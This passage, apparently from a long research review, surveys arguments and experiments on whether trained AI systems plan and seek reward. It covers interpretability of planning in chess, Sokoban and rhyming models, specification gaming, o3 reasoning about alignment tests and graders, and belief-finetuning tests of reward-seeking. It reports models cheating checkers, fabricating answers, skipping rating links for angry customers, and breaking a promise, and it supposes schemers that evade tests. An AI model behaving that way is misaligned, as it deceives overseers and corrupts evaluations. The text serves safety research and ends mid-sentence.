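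*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that nearly all animals have quite normal preferences, and that people like ice cream but not jet fuel. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that few goals are harmless in a very powerful AI, because they think only a very narrow set of drives is compatible with human flourishing in all circumstances. If they are right, a rough prediction of an AI's goals isn't enough. But this conclusion depends on how powerful the AI is and how hard it pursues its goals, as well as on how unpredictable those goals are.

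### Does evolution resemble training?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy with evolution, arguing that it is wrong to think of humans as trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. Evolution changes only genes, and most of what each person learns disappears when they die unless culture passes it on.

Pope estimates that a brain updates itself about twice a second, or roughly 1.2 billion times over a 20-year generation. Evolution makes one small change to the population's genes in the same time. Ancestral and modern people are therefore more like two separate training runs on different data, so it is not surprising that they learned to want different things.

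On this account, people like ice cream because they eat it and their brains reward them for it. Evolution could not correct that preference, but gradient descent adjusts the policy itself. If developers see a coding agent copying answers from its tests, they can train it on examples where copying earns no reward. An engineer in evolution's position could only have changed the agent's learning rules, started again with a new agent and hoped for a better result.

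*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar argument using dog breeding. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce and what environments they live in, much as developers choose training tasks and rewards. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding because it adjusts the weights directly instead of relying on useful mutations. A language model can also form a concept of what its developers want, while a dog's genes contain no concept of an ideal companion.

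The essay concedes that a model may understand its developers' intentions without caring about them. It also leaves open whether a superintelligent dog would be safe, since the dog might replace humans with owners who loved it more. Finally, it acknowledges that gradient descent has produced some strange changes in models' behavior that a few recent rewards don't usually produce in people.

Pope argues that once we understand why evolution had its results, and know that the same mechanism doesn't apply to AI, we shouldn't cite evolution at all in forecasts of AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. That seems fair, but it only shows that evolution may count as some evidence, and Pope has given good reasons to think it's weak evidence.

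Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs greatly from natural selection, but draw a less hopeful conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that human DNA holds only about 750 megabytes, so natural selection had to find simple solutions. People who seemed like good friends did well in ancestral groups, and a simple way to produce such people was to make them really care about their friends. Gradient descent can adjust billions or trillions of parameters, which leaves room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns. It can therefore produce a system that sounds friendly without making it care about anyone.

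Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same idea to Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. The model has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must happen in order, so it can take only about 500 steps before it produces the next piece of text. They guess that the model is an enormous collection of fairly shallow memorized patterns, with a lot of overlap and some deeper structure. They call this a wild guess and say that it fits the models of 2025 less well. If the guess is right, a model like Llama could have far more triggers to discover than the 20 in the example above.

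Pope's reply also has a limit that doesn't depend on biology. Gradient descent can correct a policy directly, but only where the policy's behavior affects its score. On every landing with a red pad, following the color earns the same reward as following the flags, so training doesn't favor either. If 1 percent of 10,000 training landings had used blue pads near red craters, training would have had about 100 opportunities to correct the color rule.

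Pope's distinction therefore matters most for failures that developers have thought of or come across. Even if ice cream had been common in the ancestral environment, evolution could have corrected a taste for it only by slowly changing the genes behind it. Developers can correct an unwanted preference quickly, provided that some training situation reveals it. Learning how often important preferences stay hidden requires experiments on trained agents, not just the history of human appetites.

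### The cost of assurance

Unpredictability makes it harder to show that a policy is safe. If developers can't work out its behavior from its objective or its rules, they have to test it in many situations. If it passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, they can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries. For a policy that handles a million tasks a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million tries would take about three million tests without a failure.

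These figures also apply only to situations like those tested. The red-seeking lander would pass any number of tests with red pads. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers need repeatable and predictable results, and that the variety of human values is a bad sign for anyone hoping to produce a mind with particular goals. This is a good argument against relying on a policy that nobody understands, even if the policy would have behaved well.

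But a policy that is harder to predict doesn't necessarily do more harm. Suppose a heuristic policy fails in 10 of every 1,000 new situations, nobody can predict which, and each failure costs $1,000. A maximizer with a known flaw in its objective fails in only one of the 1,000, but that one costs $1 million. The heuristic policy does $10,000 of damage and the maximizer does 100 times as much. The comparison could easily go the other way if the heuristic policy's failures cost more, as they might if it controlled a chemical plant. Developers who know about the maximizer's flaw might also be able to keep it out of the situation where it fails.

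*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes the worry about alien drives seriously but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AIs of intermediate ability, mainly because developers don't need to build AIs with long-term goals that would be good to pursue as hard as possible. An assistant with odd drives but no such goals might behave strangely in unfamiliar conditions without trying to change the world to suit its drives.

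Testing may also reveal more about a heuristic policy than about some maximizers. A lander that follows red ground does so whether or not it is being tested, so a test with a blue pad would expose the problem. A schemer that could recognize tests might pass all 3,000 and still misbehave in deployment.

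## Whether trained networks run stored rules or look ahead

Developers who only watch a lander set down on red pads can't tell which rule it follows. But researchers can examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an action, to find out whether it applies stored rules or works out what its actions will lead to. Neuroscientists have done something similar with animals, and found that when a rat reaches a decision point, activity in its hippocampus briefly sweeps ahead along the paths it could take. *Before the Choice* (2026) uses this observation as a starting point for studying language models.

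Most of this work begins with a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some fact from the activations, such as the move a chess network will make after its opponent replies. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. A probe may also be able to predict later outputs when the network isn't planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model doesn't need to plan ahead to list even numbers.

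To show that information in a network guides its behavior, researchers have to change that information and see whether the behavior changes to match. They can delete some of the activations, replace them with activations from a different input (activation patching), or push them in a chosen direction (steering).

### Planned rhymes in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it completes a rhyming couplet, it might choose the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it might choose early and write toward that word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested which of these happens in 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. One prompt was "She felt a sudden sense of fright", which a model might follow with a line ending in "night".

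In the larger models, a probe at the line break could often read the coming rhyme, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a version of the first line that ended in "fear". If the model kept its plan there, the second line should now rhyme with "fear". They also tried the same replacement at the last word of the first line. This table gives the share of completions that took up the new rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer:

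| Model | Replacement at the last word | Replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Replacing a single layer there changed the rhyme in up to 63 percent of completions. Most of the effect passed through five attention heads, which are components that copy information from one position in the text to another. The other 13 models seem to go back to the rhyme word when they have to produce the rhyme, although probes found rhyme information at the line break in several of them. The test used only five pairs of words, so the true figure for Gemma-3-27B could be anywhere from 48 to 78 percent. The test also can't rule out that some models choose the whole rhyming word while still reading the end of the first line.

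Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter definition of planning. A model must represent a future word, and that representation must both cause the model to write the word and shape the words leading up to it so that it fits. Their simplest test uses English articles. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model has to write "an" first, so it must already represent the noun. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right.

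Hanna and Ameisen found features (patterns of activity with a recognizable meaning) inside the models for words such as "accountant". Switching these features off made "an" less likely in cases a model had got right. Making them five times as strong made "an" more likely in cases it had got wrong.

The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. Near the end of the second line, they retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first and chose a word to match. When the researchers substituted a different sound, the larger models ended the line with the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the models weren't choosing earlier words to set up the rhyme.

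In 2025, Anthropic researchers found stronger evidence of planning in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It represented "rabbit" ahead of time, and when the researchers altered that representation, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts the finding as evidence against the view that a system trained to predict the next token can look only one token ahead. That seems right, but given the results from open models, we can't assume other language models plan their rhymes in the same way.

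The plans that researchers can read from a model become less detailed over longer stretches. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, as it chose among four possible moves at each step. The best probe predicted the next move 66 percent of the time, but predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1 percent of the time, so the model held some information about moves that far ahead, but not a detailed plan.

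How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), a model solving short path-finding problems held 7.6 times as much information about a correct route it didn't take as about an unrelated decoy. On long problems the ratio was 1.45, and accuracy fell from 92 to 60 percent.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they might in principle have the answer planned before they start. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that probes could sometimes detect a hint of the final answer early in the reasoning. But this hint was less accurate than the answers models gave without written reasoning, so it was probably a first impression rather than a finished plan.

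### Arithmetic and orbits

Networks can also solve problems by combining many stored rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm like the column-by-column addition taught in school. One neuron they examined favors answers such as 5, 05, 005 and 905. They classified it under two heuristics, one for a pattern of digits and one for results between 4 and 6. The ten answers it favors most also include 948 and 891, which don't seem to fit either heuristic.

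Heuristics as rough as these can still combine to produce an exact answer. Suppose a model has to add 47 and 38. One neuron makes answers from 80 to 89 more likely, and another makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Ten numbers below 100 fit each heuristic, but only 85 fits both. Twenty such rules, ten for each digit, would be enough to pick out any answer from 0 to 99. A model can therefore get sums right that it never saw in training without having learned the addition method taught in school.

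Orbits show a similar gap between good predictions and the principle behind them. Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), studied a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, that predicted the motion of planets. By Newton's law, a star of mass M pulls a planet at distance r toward it with acceleration

a = GM/r²

where G is a constant. They wanted to know whether the network had learned this law or only how orbits usually continue. Their test, an inductive bias probe, gives a network a small amount of new data and examines how it extrapolates. If the network had learned Newton's law, its guesses should have leaned toward the true forces, and they didn't. This matters off-distribution, because models that did better on such tests also did better when the researchers fine-tuned them for new tasks that depended on the same principle.

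The orbit result depends partly on the network's setup. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to missing assumptions and builds them in. For instance, the original network received coordinates as separate tokens, so at the start of training it treated neighboring positions as unrelated. How much of the past a network received as input also affected which model of the orbits it learned.

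A standard approximation of the equation of motion suggests why. If x(t) is the planet's position at step t and Δt is the time between steps, then

x(t+1) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t−1) + a·Δt²

A network that sees only the last two positions can't predict the next one well unless it works out the acceleration, which comes from the force. A network with a long record of past positions can fit a curve to the whole orbit, as Kepler did, without using the force. So the failure to find Newton's law is evidence about what training produced under particular conditions. Researchers could change the outcome with a few general assumptions, without telling the network the law.

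### Look-ahead and caution in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a separate search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the part of the network that proposes moves, without the search. It proposes a move from a single position in one pass, and still has a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these are more likely to require look-ahead.

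In one of these puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White delivers checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could replace those on h4 with activations from a slightly different chess position. They measured the effect on the network's log-odds for the correct move.

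Across the puzzles, replacing the activations on the square of the player's later move lowered the log-odds by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, enough to reduce a probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. The researchers expected large effects on the square of the first move and on the square where the two positions differed. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

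One attention head carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. The researchers set a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. This lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also predicted the later move with 92 percent accuracy on the trained network, compared with 15 percent on an untrained copy.

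Jenner and colleagues traced only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't establish that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does compare them and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies a lot with the position.

Even when a network looks ahead, something else may determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move each layer of the same network would have played. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output was a different move. In nearly half of them, the correct line ended in checkmate. The look-ahead seemed to be working normally in these puzzles, because a probe could predict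 the later move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved.

The correct moves in these puzzles were usually aggressive. About 87 percent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. To find out whether the later layers favored safety, Sandmann and colleagues calculated how much each layer's choices would change some property c of the position on average:

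Δc(layer) = Σ π(m) · Δc(m)

The sum covers all legal moves m, where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to m and Δc(m) is how much m changes the property, such as the safety of the player's king. If a layer gives 70 percent to a move that adds 20 points of king safety and 30 percent to one that removes 10, its score is 14 − 3 = 11 points.

The later layers put more weight on protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attacking. When the researchers steered layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles than before in a general set of 10,000, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

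The training objective wouldn't have rewarded the cautious moves in these puzzles. Leela's network is trained to match the results of a long search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the failed puzzles, it put an average of 93 percent of its weight on the correct move. Such positions were probably too rare in training to correct a bias toward safe moves that works well in ordinary games.

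This is close to what Tooby and Cosmides mean by executing an adaptation, and it happens in a network that has already found the better move. So a network can use both stored rules and look-ahead. But Sandmann and colleagues haven't worked out how the network implements its caution, and they ran their causal tests on only one network.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

The chess network learned by imitating moves chosen by a search program, so it had good examples of looking ahead. Agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban have learned to plan without such examples. The player pushes four boxes around a small grid with walls until each box stands on a target square. Since the player can't pull a box, one wrong push can make the level impossible to solve. In the usual training setup, the agent loses 0.1 points for each step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again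 and gains 10 for finishing the level.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network on this game with a model-free method, the kind that Gwern argued could still produce a planner. They used probes to predict, from the activations for each square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent replaced some that turned out to be blocked.

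Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They altered its activations to make it represent the long route as its plan, then checked whether it solved the level that way. The intervention worked 90 to 99 percent of the time when the choice concerned the agent's own path, depending on which layer they altered, and 56 to 81 percent of the time when it concerned a box's path. Random changes of similar size succeeded about 30 percent of the time for the agent's path and 4 to 32 percent for the box's, so the plans influenced what the agent did.

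The agent's plans improve when it has more time to compute. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that a similar agent sometimes walks in circles before making a move it can't undo (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). Its plan changes 60 percent faster during these detours than at other times. The researchers could predict how its boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy.

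*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the planning mechanism from the network's weights. The network's memory contains channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board. In a channel for moving right, high numbers mark the squares from which a box will go right. One set of weights extends a route a square or so at a time. When the route runs into a wall, negative numbers travel back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. If two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

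To test this account, the researchers erased the stored contents of the 59 channels that represent paths, and the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. The number of channels only partly explains this difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share by 41.3 percent. When the researchers made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level, where memorized moves for familiar boards would hardly have helped.

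Whether the agent is searching depends partly on how we define search. The 2024 study found no sign that it generates several plans, predicts the value of each and selects the best, but reported low confidence in this conclusion. The later study describes routes that compete and get pruned, which resembles search, but it found that the agent doesn't evaluate routes by the reward they will bring.

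Suppose the agent has one box left and can push it to the target in 10 steps or in 14. The shorter route earns 1 + 10 − 1.0 = 10 points, and the longer one earns 1 + 10 − 1.4 = 9.6. An agent that calculated its reward would compare these totals. The Sokoban agent's activations along a route don't weaken as the route gets longer. It usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to its target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. So even this planner uses a shortcut in place of part of its training objective.

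### What a capable agent has to know

A system can look ahead only if it can predict what its actions will lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, however its developers trained it. They also showed how to recover the model by giving the agent different goals and watching what it does.

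Suppose a robot has a red button, a blue button and a sticky door that opens on 30 percent of pushes. We tell the robot to press one button and then push the door 100 times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than k times. A capable robot will press blue when k is 10 and red when k is 50. By repeating the test with different values of k, we find that it switches at about 30. We can thus infer the door's probability of opening from the robot's choices, without asking the robot about it.

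The theorem makes several assumptions about the environment. It has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, the agent can see its full state, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose randomly. A goal can consist of up to n steps that the agent must complete in order, and the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate P̂ that we recover satisfies

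|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, if P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals with 101 steps, and at most about 0.007 for one that can handle 10,001 steps. An agent therefore needs a more accurate model to succeed at longer goals. If it only has to bring about an immediate result, the researchers show that its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

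The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001 and the agent handles goals with 101 steps, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times P. An agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions and still contain very little information about events that were rare in training, and those events may matter most off-distribution.

Real agents may not meet the conditions exactly. In a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from an agent as long as it did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to environments that agents can only partly see and to agents that choose randomly, provided that these agents achieve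 more than half of the best possible chance of success.

The theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's policy, but Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove the agent uses the model to plan ahead. A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also meet the conditions, because anyone could recover the probabilities from its entries. Such a table would be impractically large, since the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with their length. The agent therefore probably uses a more compact method, but the proof doesn't identify one.

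A world model is also different from an objective. It predicts what will happen after each action, and an agent could use the same predictions to open a door, keep it shut or break it. In the theorem, the person testing the agent supplies the goal. Inferring an agent's own goal from its behavior and environment is a separate problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. In general, we can identify the goal completely only by observing the agent's optimal behavior in several environments.

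Networks can contain a model of the world without any obvious objective. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers didn't give it the rules or show it a board, but they could recover the full position from its activations using probes. When they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The network only had to predict legal moves, not try to win.

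### Planning toward a box and planning toward reward

A network can also look ahead without pursuing reward. The Sokoban agent plans routes that put boxes on targets, and doing so earned reward during training. But its input is an image of the board, which shows the targets and not the points. Researchers have found nothing in its path channels that represents reward as something it could pursue separately from the boxes. With respect to reward, the agent is still an adaptation executer, and planning is one of its adaptations.

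Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They argue that it proves such agents exist, and note that the way it values routes differs from the training reward, though harmlessly. The term is reasonable here, but the agent isn't evidence for Christiano's prediction that training will strengthen reasoning about reward. To support that prediction, researchers would have to find a representation of the reward itself and show that changing this representation redirects the agent's plans.

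Evidence of look-ahead in chess and rhyming does not show that a network pursues reward. A network that looks for checkmate may have no goal beyond the position on the board, and a language model that prepares for the word "rabbit" is planning only one line ahead. A policy could also pursue reward with very little look-ahead, for example by recognizing what a grader rates highly and writing more of it.

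A policy that plans toward a local target can stay competent on unfamiliar boards, even if the target is slightly wrong. But a target such as getting a box onto its square gives the agent no reason to gain control of anything else.

These studies reveal little about the goals of large deployed models. The Sokoban network in the 2024 study has about 1.3 million parameters, and the chess network has 109 million. In both games, researchers knew the possible moves, so they could train probes to look for them. They don't have a comparable list of the things a general-purpose assistant might want. Hanna and Ameisen note that a hidden goal may not produce any single revealing word that researchers could trace back through the network. Researchers would have to start from a broader action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, and few have tried this.

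How a model is trained may also affect whether it plans. During pretraining, a language model always continues from the correct text, even if its own previous word would have been wrong. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that it may therefore face less pressure to plan than a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which must continue from its own earlier choices. If so, results from small models that have had little reinforcement learning could underestimate how much deployed agents plan internally. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) say that modern AI agents appear to reason, but that it is unresolved whether they internally optimize a goal.

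## Whether reinforcement learning makes language models aim at the grader

As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeker behaves like a model that does what the developers intend. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either.

Many shortcuts in machine learning stay hidden like this. One neural network that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays had learned to recognize which hospital took the picture. Developers can often correct a shortcut by adding training examples where it gives the wrong answer. For example, they could add blue landing pads to the training of a lander that follows red ground. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this may not correct reward-seeking, because the new examples are graded too, and a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will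 do well on them.

### Cheating out of habit

A model that cheats may be seeking reward, or it may be following a heuristic, such as marking every test that looks difficult as "skip" so that it no longer counts. Researchers call the cheating reward hacking in either case. Conversely, a reward-seeker with an accurate grader might never cheat, because honest work would earn it the most reward.

Reinforcement learning seems to make cheating more common. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested four pairs of open models in eight settings. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by giving the first more training, which included reinforcement learning for reasoning. One setting is a data-entry job in which a task file is empty and a program checks only the format of the answers. A model cheats if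 it invents an answer without mentioning the missing data. In another setting, a customer-service model is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its work. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link with angry customers than with friendly ones.

In all four pairs, the second model cheated more, by between 32 and 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since the earlier models had more trouble getting far enough in the complicated settings to cheat.

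A model that has learned a general interest in the grader should cheat more wherever it can game its score, while one that has learned a collection of coding tricks should cheat more mainly in code. The results fall between these two predictions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the increase in cheating came from exploits that earned reward in training and how much came from the style of reasoning that such training produces.

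They also varied how long models reasoned before acting. More reasoning might reduce cheating if cheating is a reflex that a model can reconsider, or increase it if cheating depends on reasoning. All six models in this comparison cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. However, the two Claude models cheated at least as much with no written reasoning as with any amount of it, so both explanations may be partly right.

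Models don't always learn to cheat easily. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the open research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed program for checking answers. The group measured cheating as the reward from the flawed checker minus the reward from a secure one. In a training run with a Qwen 3 model, this difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward did. Part of the difference came from honest programs with bugs that the flawed checkers passed. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

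EleutherAI then finetuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. So two models can be about equally able to find exploits but differ greatly in how often they use them unprompted.

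A small model may need more than knowledge of the exploits to use them. *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* describes a Qwen model that learned about them from documents. Before any reinforcement learning, the model used an exploit in 2.1 percent of attempts when the prompt asked it to cheat, compared with 0.9 percent for the standard version. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but it isn't clear that they cheat more often.

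Researchers need to know whether a model would stop cheating if it thought the grader rewarded something else, because they can't determine what it is aiming at just by counting how often it cheats.

### Reasoning about the score

Language models' written reasoning sometimes concerns how a task will be scored. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which OpenAI published on its alignment research blog. A language model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in its prompt, much as a tabletop player metagames by using knowledge from outside the story to choose a move.

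Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. This part targeted capabilities and came before any safety training. As it progressed, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent on actual alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both. In a scenario called Log Falsification, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

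This reasoning could be elaborate and confused. In one response, the model considered whether another language model would judge how believable its false report was. It called the scoring process an evaluation in one place and a training environment in another. As training went on, the model used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" more often for whatever might be assessing it.

A model can reason about its grader without acting on that reasoning. In a scenario about a survey on power-seeking, the model considered oversight increasingly often during training, but the share of misaligned actions ended up close to where it started. In their written reasoning, models also tend to move between several guesses about what the environment rewards, so it is hard to tell which one led to the final action. A model may also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

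Metagaming was very rare in samples of ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's replies, though Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn against comparing the two rates. Both rates include only metagaming that a model wrote down and a monitor flagged, so the true rates could be higher. Ordinary requests probably also contain fewer hints of a grader than the test scenarios do.

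### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Researchers can test for reward-seeking more directly by changing what a model believes about its grader, most simply by putting the information in the prompt. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed that a grader would reward an even one. A checkpoint of o3 saved near the end of this stretch of training answered 4.

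Højmark, Scheurer and their colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, don't trust prompts to measure how strong this tendency is. A capable model may recognize the stated conflict as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. When the researchers put the conflict in the user's message, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leaned toward the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. After they added one line hinting at a hidden task, the model leaned slightly away from the grader, by 9 and 5 points.

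They therefore changed the model's beliefs by finetuning it on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, memos and blog posts. For each experiment, they made two copies of a model. For example, one might learn that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones, and the other would learn the reverse. Each copy was trained on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens, with equal amounts about the grader and the opposing authority. The documents never described AI models following these preferences, because a model could then have imitated that behavior.

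The experiments include an opposing authority because teaching a model about only one authority at a time caused a problem in early versions. Researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and its documents described an invented European law that favored a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it adopted the style. In the same way, a model that learns what graders reward might assume that users want the same thing and change its code to help them. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences should rule this out.

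The main experiments used three choices of coding style:

- building a list in a single expression or with a loop;
- single or double quotation marks;
- catching errors or letting the program stop.

These choices have no correct answer, so a model has little independent reason to prefer one side. The opposing authority was the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership or the invented European law. The law served as a control because it has little to do with a model's usual situation.

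Let R be the share of a copy's programs that use style f. In the first copy, the grader G rewards f and the opposing authority D wants the alternative, ¬f. In the second copy, these preferences are reversed. The grader gap is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

For example, if the first copy uses single quotes in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 points. The gap would be 100 for a model that always did what it thought the grader rewarded, −100 for one that always followed the other authority, and zero for one that ignored both.

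A style that a model already uses almost always, or almost never, can't move many points in that direction. For averages across styles and tasks, the researchers therefore compared log-odds:

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

where logit R is the log-odds of R.

### Checks on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues first tested their method on models whose aims they had chosen, to check that it didn't always point to the grader. They finetuned three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version aimed to please. When the grader's and users' preferences conflicted, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points on list-building style.

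The version that pleased users was less convincing, because on three of the four sets of tasks it leaned slightly toward the grader when users and the grader conflicted. The researchers point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and that finetuning moved it toward the users on all four sets. They attribute the remaining lean to weak finetuning, but the evidence for this is mixed. When asked which authority it served, this version named the users 82 percent of the time, while the other two named their own authorities 94 and 99 percent of the time. But in a separate test of behavior, it followed its authority about as often as the others followed theirs. Changes in the gap seem more trustworthy than the size of any single gap.

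They also repeated one experiment five times with different samples of documents. The rate of the style they measured ranged from 82 to 88 percent. This range may understate the variation, because any two samples shared more than 80 percent of their documents and the experiment used an earlier version of the procedure.

### The o3 checkpoints

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from the same stretch of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then compared the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

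On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew against all three other authorities between the early and late checkpoints. The estimated probability of a real increase was close to 100 percent in each case. Gaps between the other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to any authority its documents described. But on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 17 percent.

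The most striking result concerns honesty. In this test, an agent has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a file-editing tool. It then finds that it can't finish its coding task without that tool. This time the documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The share of attempts in which the agent broke its promise was:

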